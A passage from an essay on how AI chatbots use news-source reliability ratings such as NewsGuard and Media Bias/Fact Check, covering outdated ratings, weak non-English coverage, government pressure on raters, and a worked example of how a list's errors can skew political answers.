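An error in one reliability label can spread to many AI systems. Until recently, NewsGuard claimed in its label for the Free Beacon that the site had occasionally published false information. Its only example was an article about Vot-ER, a nonprofit that helps doctors register patients to vote, and its partnership with the medical software company Epic. After the Free Beacon produced two web pages that supported its article, NewsGuard removed the example without accepting that it had been wrong. The example had not affected the score, but any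 AI company that had copied the label would still have the old version. Developers can reduce this risk by linking each stored rating to the rater's current entry and passing on corrections automatically.

**Models can retain outdated ratings.** NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after contact with its analysts, which is about one in eighteen of those it has rated. A model that learned the old ratings may go on penalising these sites until its developer retrains it. It may also keep trusting a source that has changed for the worse, as Voice of America did when it lost its editorial independence. A chatbot can avoid both problems by looking up the rating when it answers and checking its date.

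**Coverage outside English is poor.** NewsGuard operates in nine countries, and Media Bias/Fact Check developed its political scale mainly for the United States, which fits Germany's many parties badly. The criteria can also disadvantage careful outlets elsewhere. NewsGuard deducts 5 points from a newspaper that hides its reporters' names because they are in danger, and admits this is a weakness. If the paper also publishes no correction for a year, perhaps because it is small and careful, it can lose another 12.5 points, leaving it with at most 82.5. Local journalists could adapt the criteria, and language models could help them cover more outlets, since the method Mujahid and colleagues tested predicted ratings much better than earlier methods. In the meantime, a system should treat an unrated outlet as unknown rather than unreliable.

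If a developer trains a model on text that includes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and then tests whether it agrees with them, a high score may show only that the model remembers the list. Wenzel Neves and colleagues raise this doubt about their own results, since two of their three models named the raters when giving reasons. A better test would use outlets that the raters had not assessed when the model finished training, or compare the model's scores with a random sample of checked claims. The second approach would also test the list.

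**Governments can put pressure on raters.** Whatever the agency's motive, the FTC's demand took up NewsGuard's time and led to legal fees. A rater in that position might soften its ratings of outlets with powerful friends, and every AI system with a live feed would quickly copy the change. Live updates keep ratings current, but they make this problem worse. Developers could keep old versions of the ratings and have someone examine any large change that the outlet's own conduct doesn't explain. Using raters in several countries would also help. Bad actors could also create fake review sites to influence what models learn about news sources, Yang and Menczer warn.

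**Users and publishers may be unable to see or contest a rating.** The Free Beacon could challenge its label because NewsGuard publishes it. The American Lyme Disease Foundation has no published rating to challenge when a model confuses it with an animal rights group, and the user doesn't know that a rating affected the answer. A chatbot that discounts a source could name the rating, the rater and the date, and link to the rating. The developer could also accept complaints from publishers and check that the model has identified the right organisation. Both steps are harder when a model is trained on ratings than when it gets them from a feed, because a single judgement is hard to trace in the model's weights.

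### The case for using a disputed list

A model that uses no reliability list will still favour some sources over others, so developers can't avoid the dispute by leaving lists out. Without outside ratings, the model relies on its training, and the experiments described above found that its preferences can then reflect popularity, repetition, mistaken identity and a political tilt. A published list has criteria that people can dispute and entries that the rater can correct. It may also be more accurate than the model's own preferences, since the main expert lists broadly agree on how to rank outlets, though less so for those in the middle.

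Even a list with many errors can improve the sources a chatbot reads. Suppose a search returns pages from 100 outlets, of which 70 are careful and 30 careless, and a list misjudges one in ten of each. A system that uses only the outlets the list approves keeps 63 careful outlets and 3 careless ones. The share of careless outlets falls from 30% to about 5%, but the system also loses 7 careful ones.

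The harm depends on which outlets those 7 are. If they all belong to one political side that has only 20 careful outlets in the search, the system loses 35% of that side's careful outlets and none of the other's. The list's average accuracy is the same, but its errors distort political answers. This is the serious form of the critics' objection. An average correlation with other lists can't rule it out, so developers would have to measure errors separately for each political side, country and subject.

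As with ownership labels, a mistaken rating does less damage if it only sets the starting point for an outlet's track record than if it excludes the outlet. A list is most useful for unfamiliar outlets that nobody has time to check, and much less useful when the chatbot can open the court judgment or inspection report that a story describes. In the China Daily case, a developer could use NewsGuard's score as a rough guide to routine news, set a much lower starting point for claims about the Chinese government's conduct, and show users both judgements.
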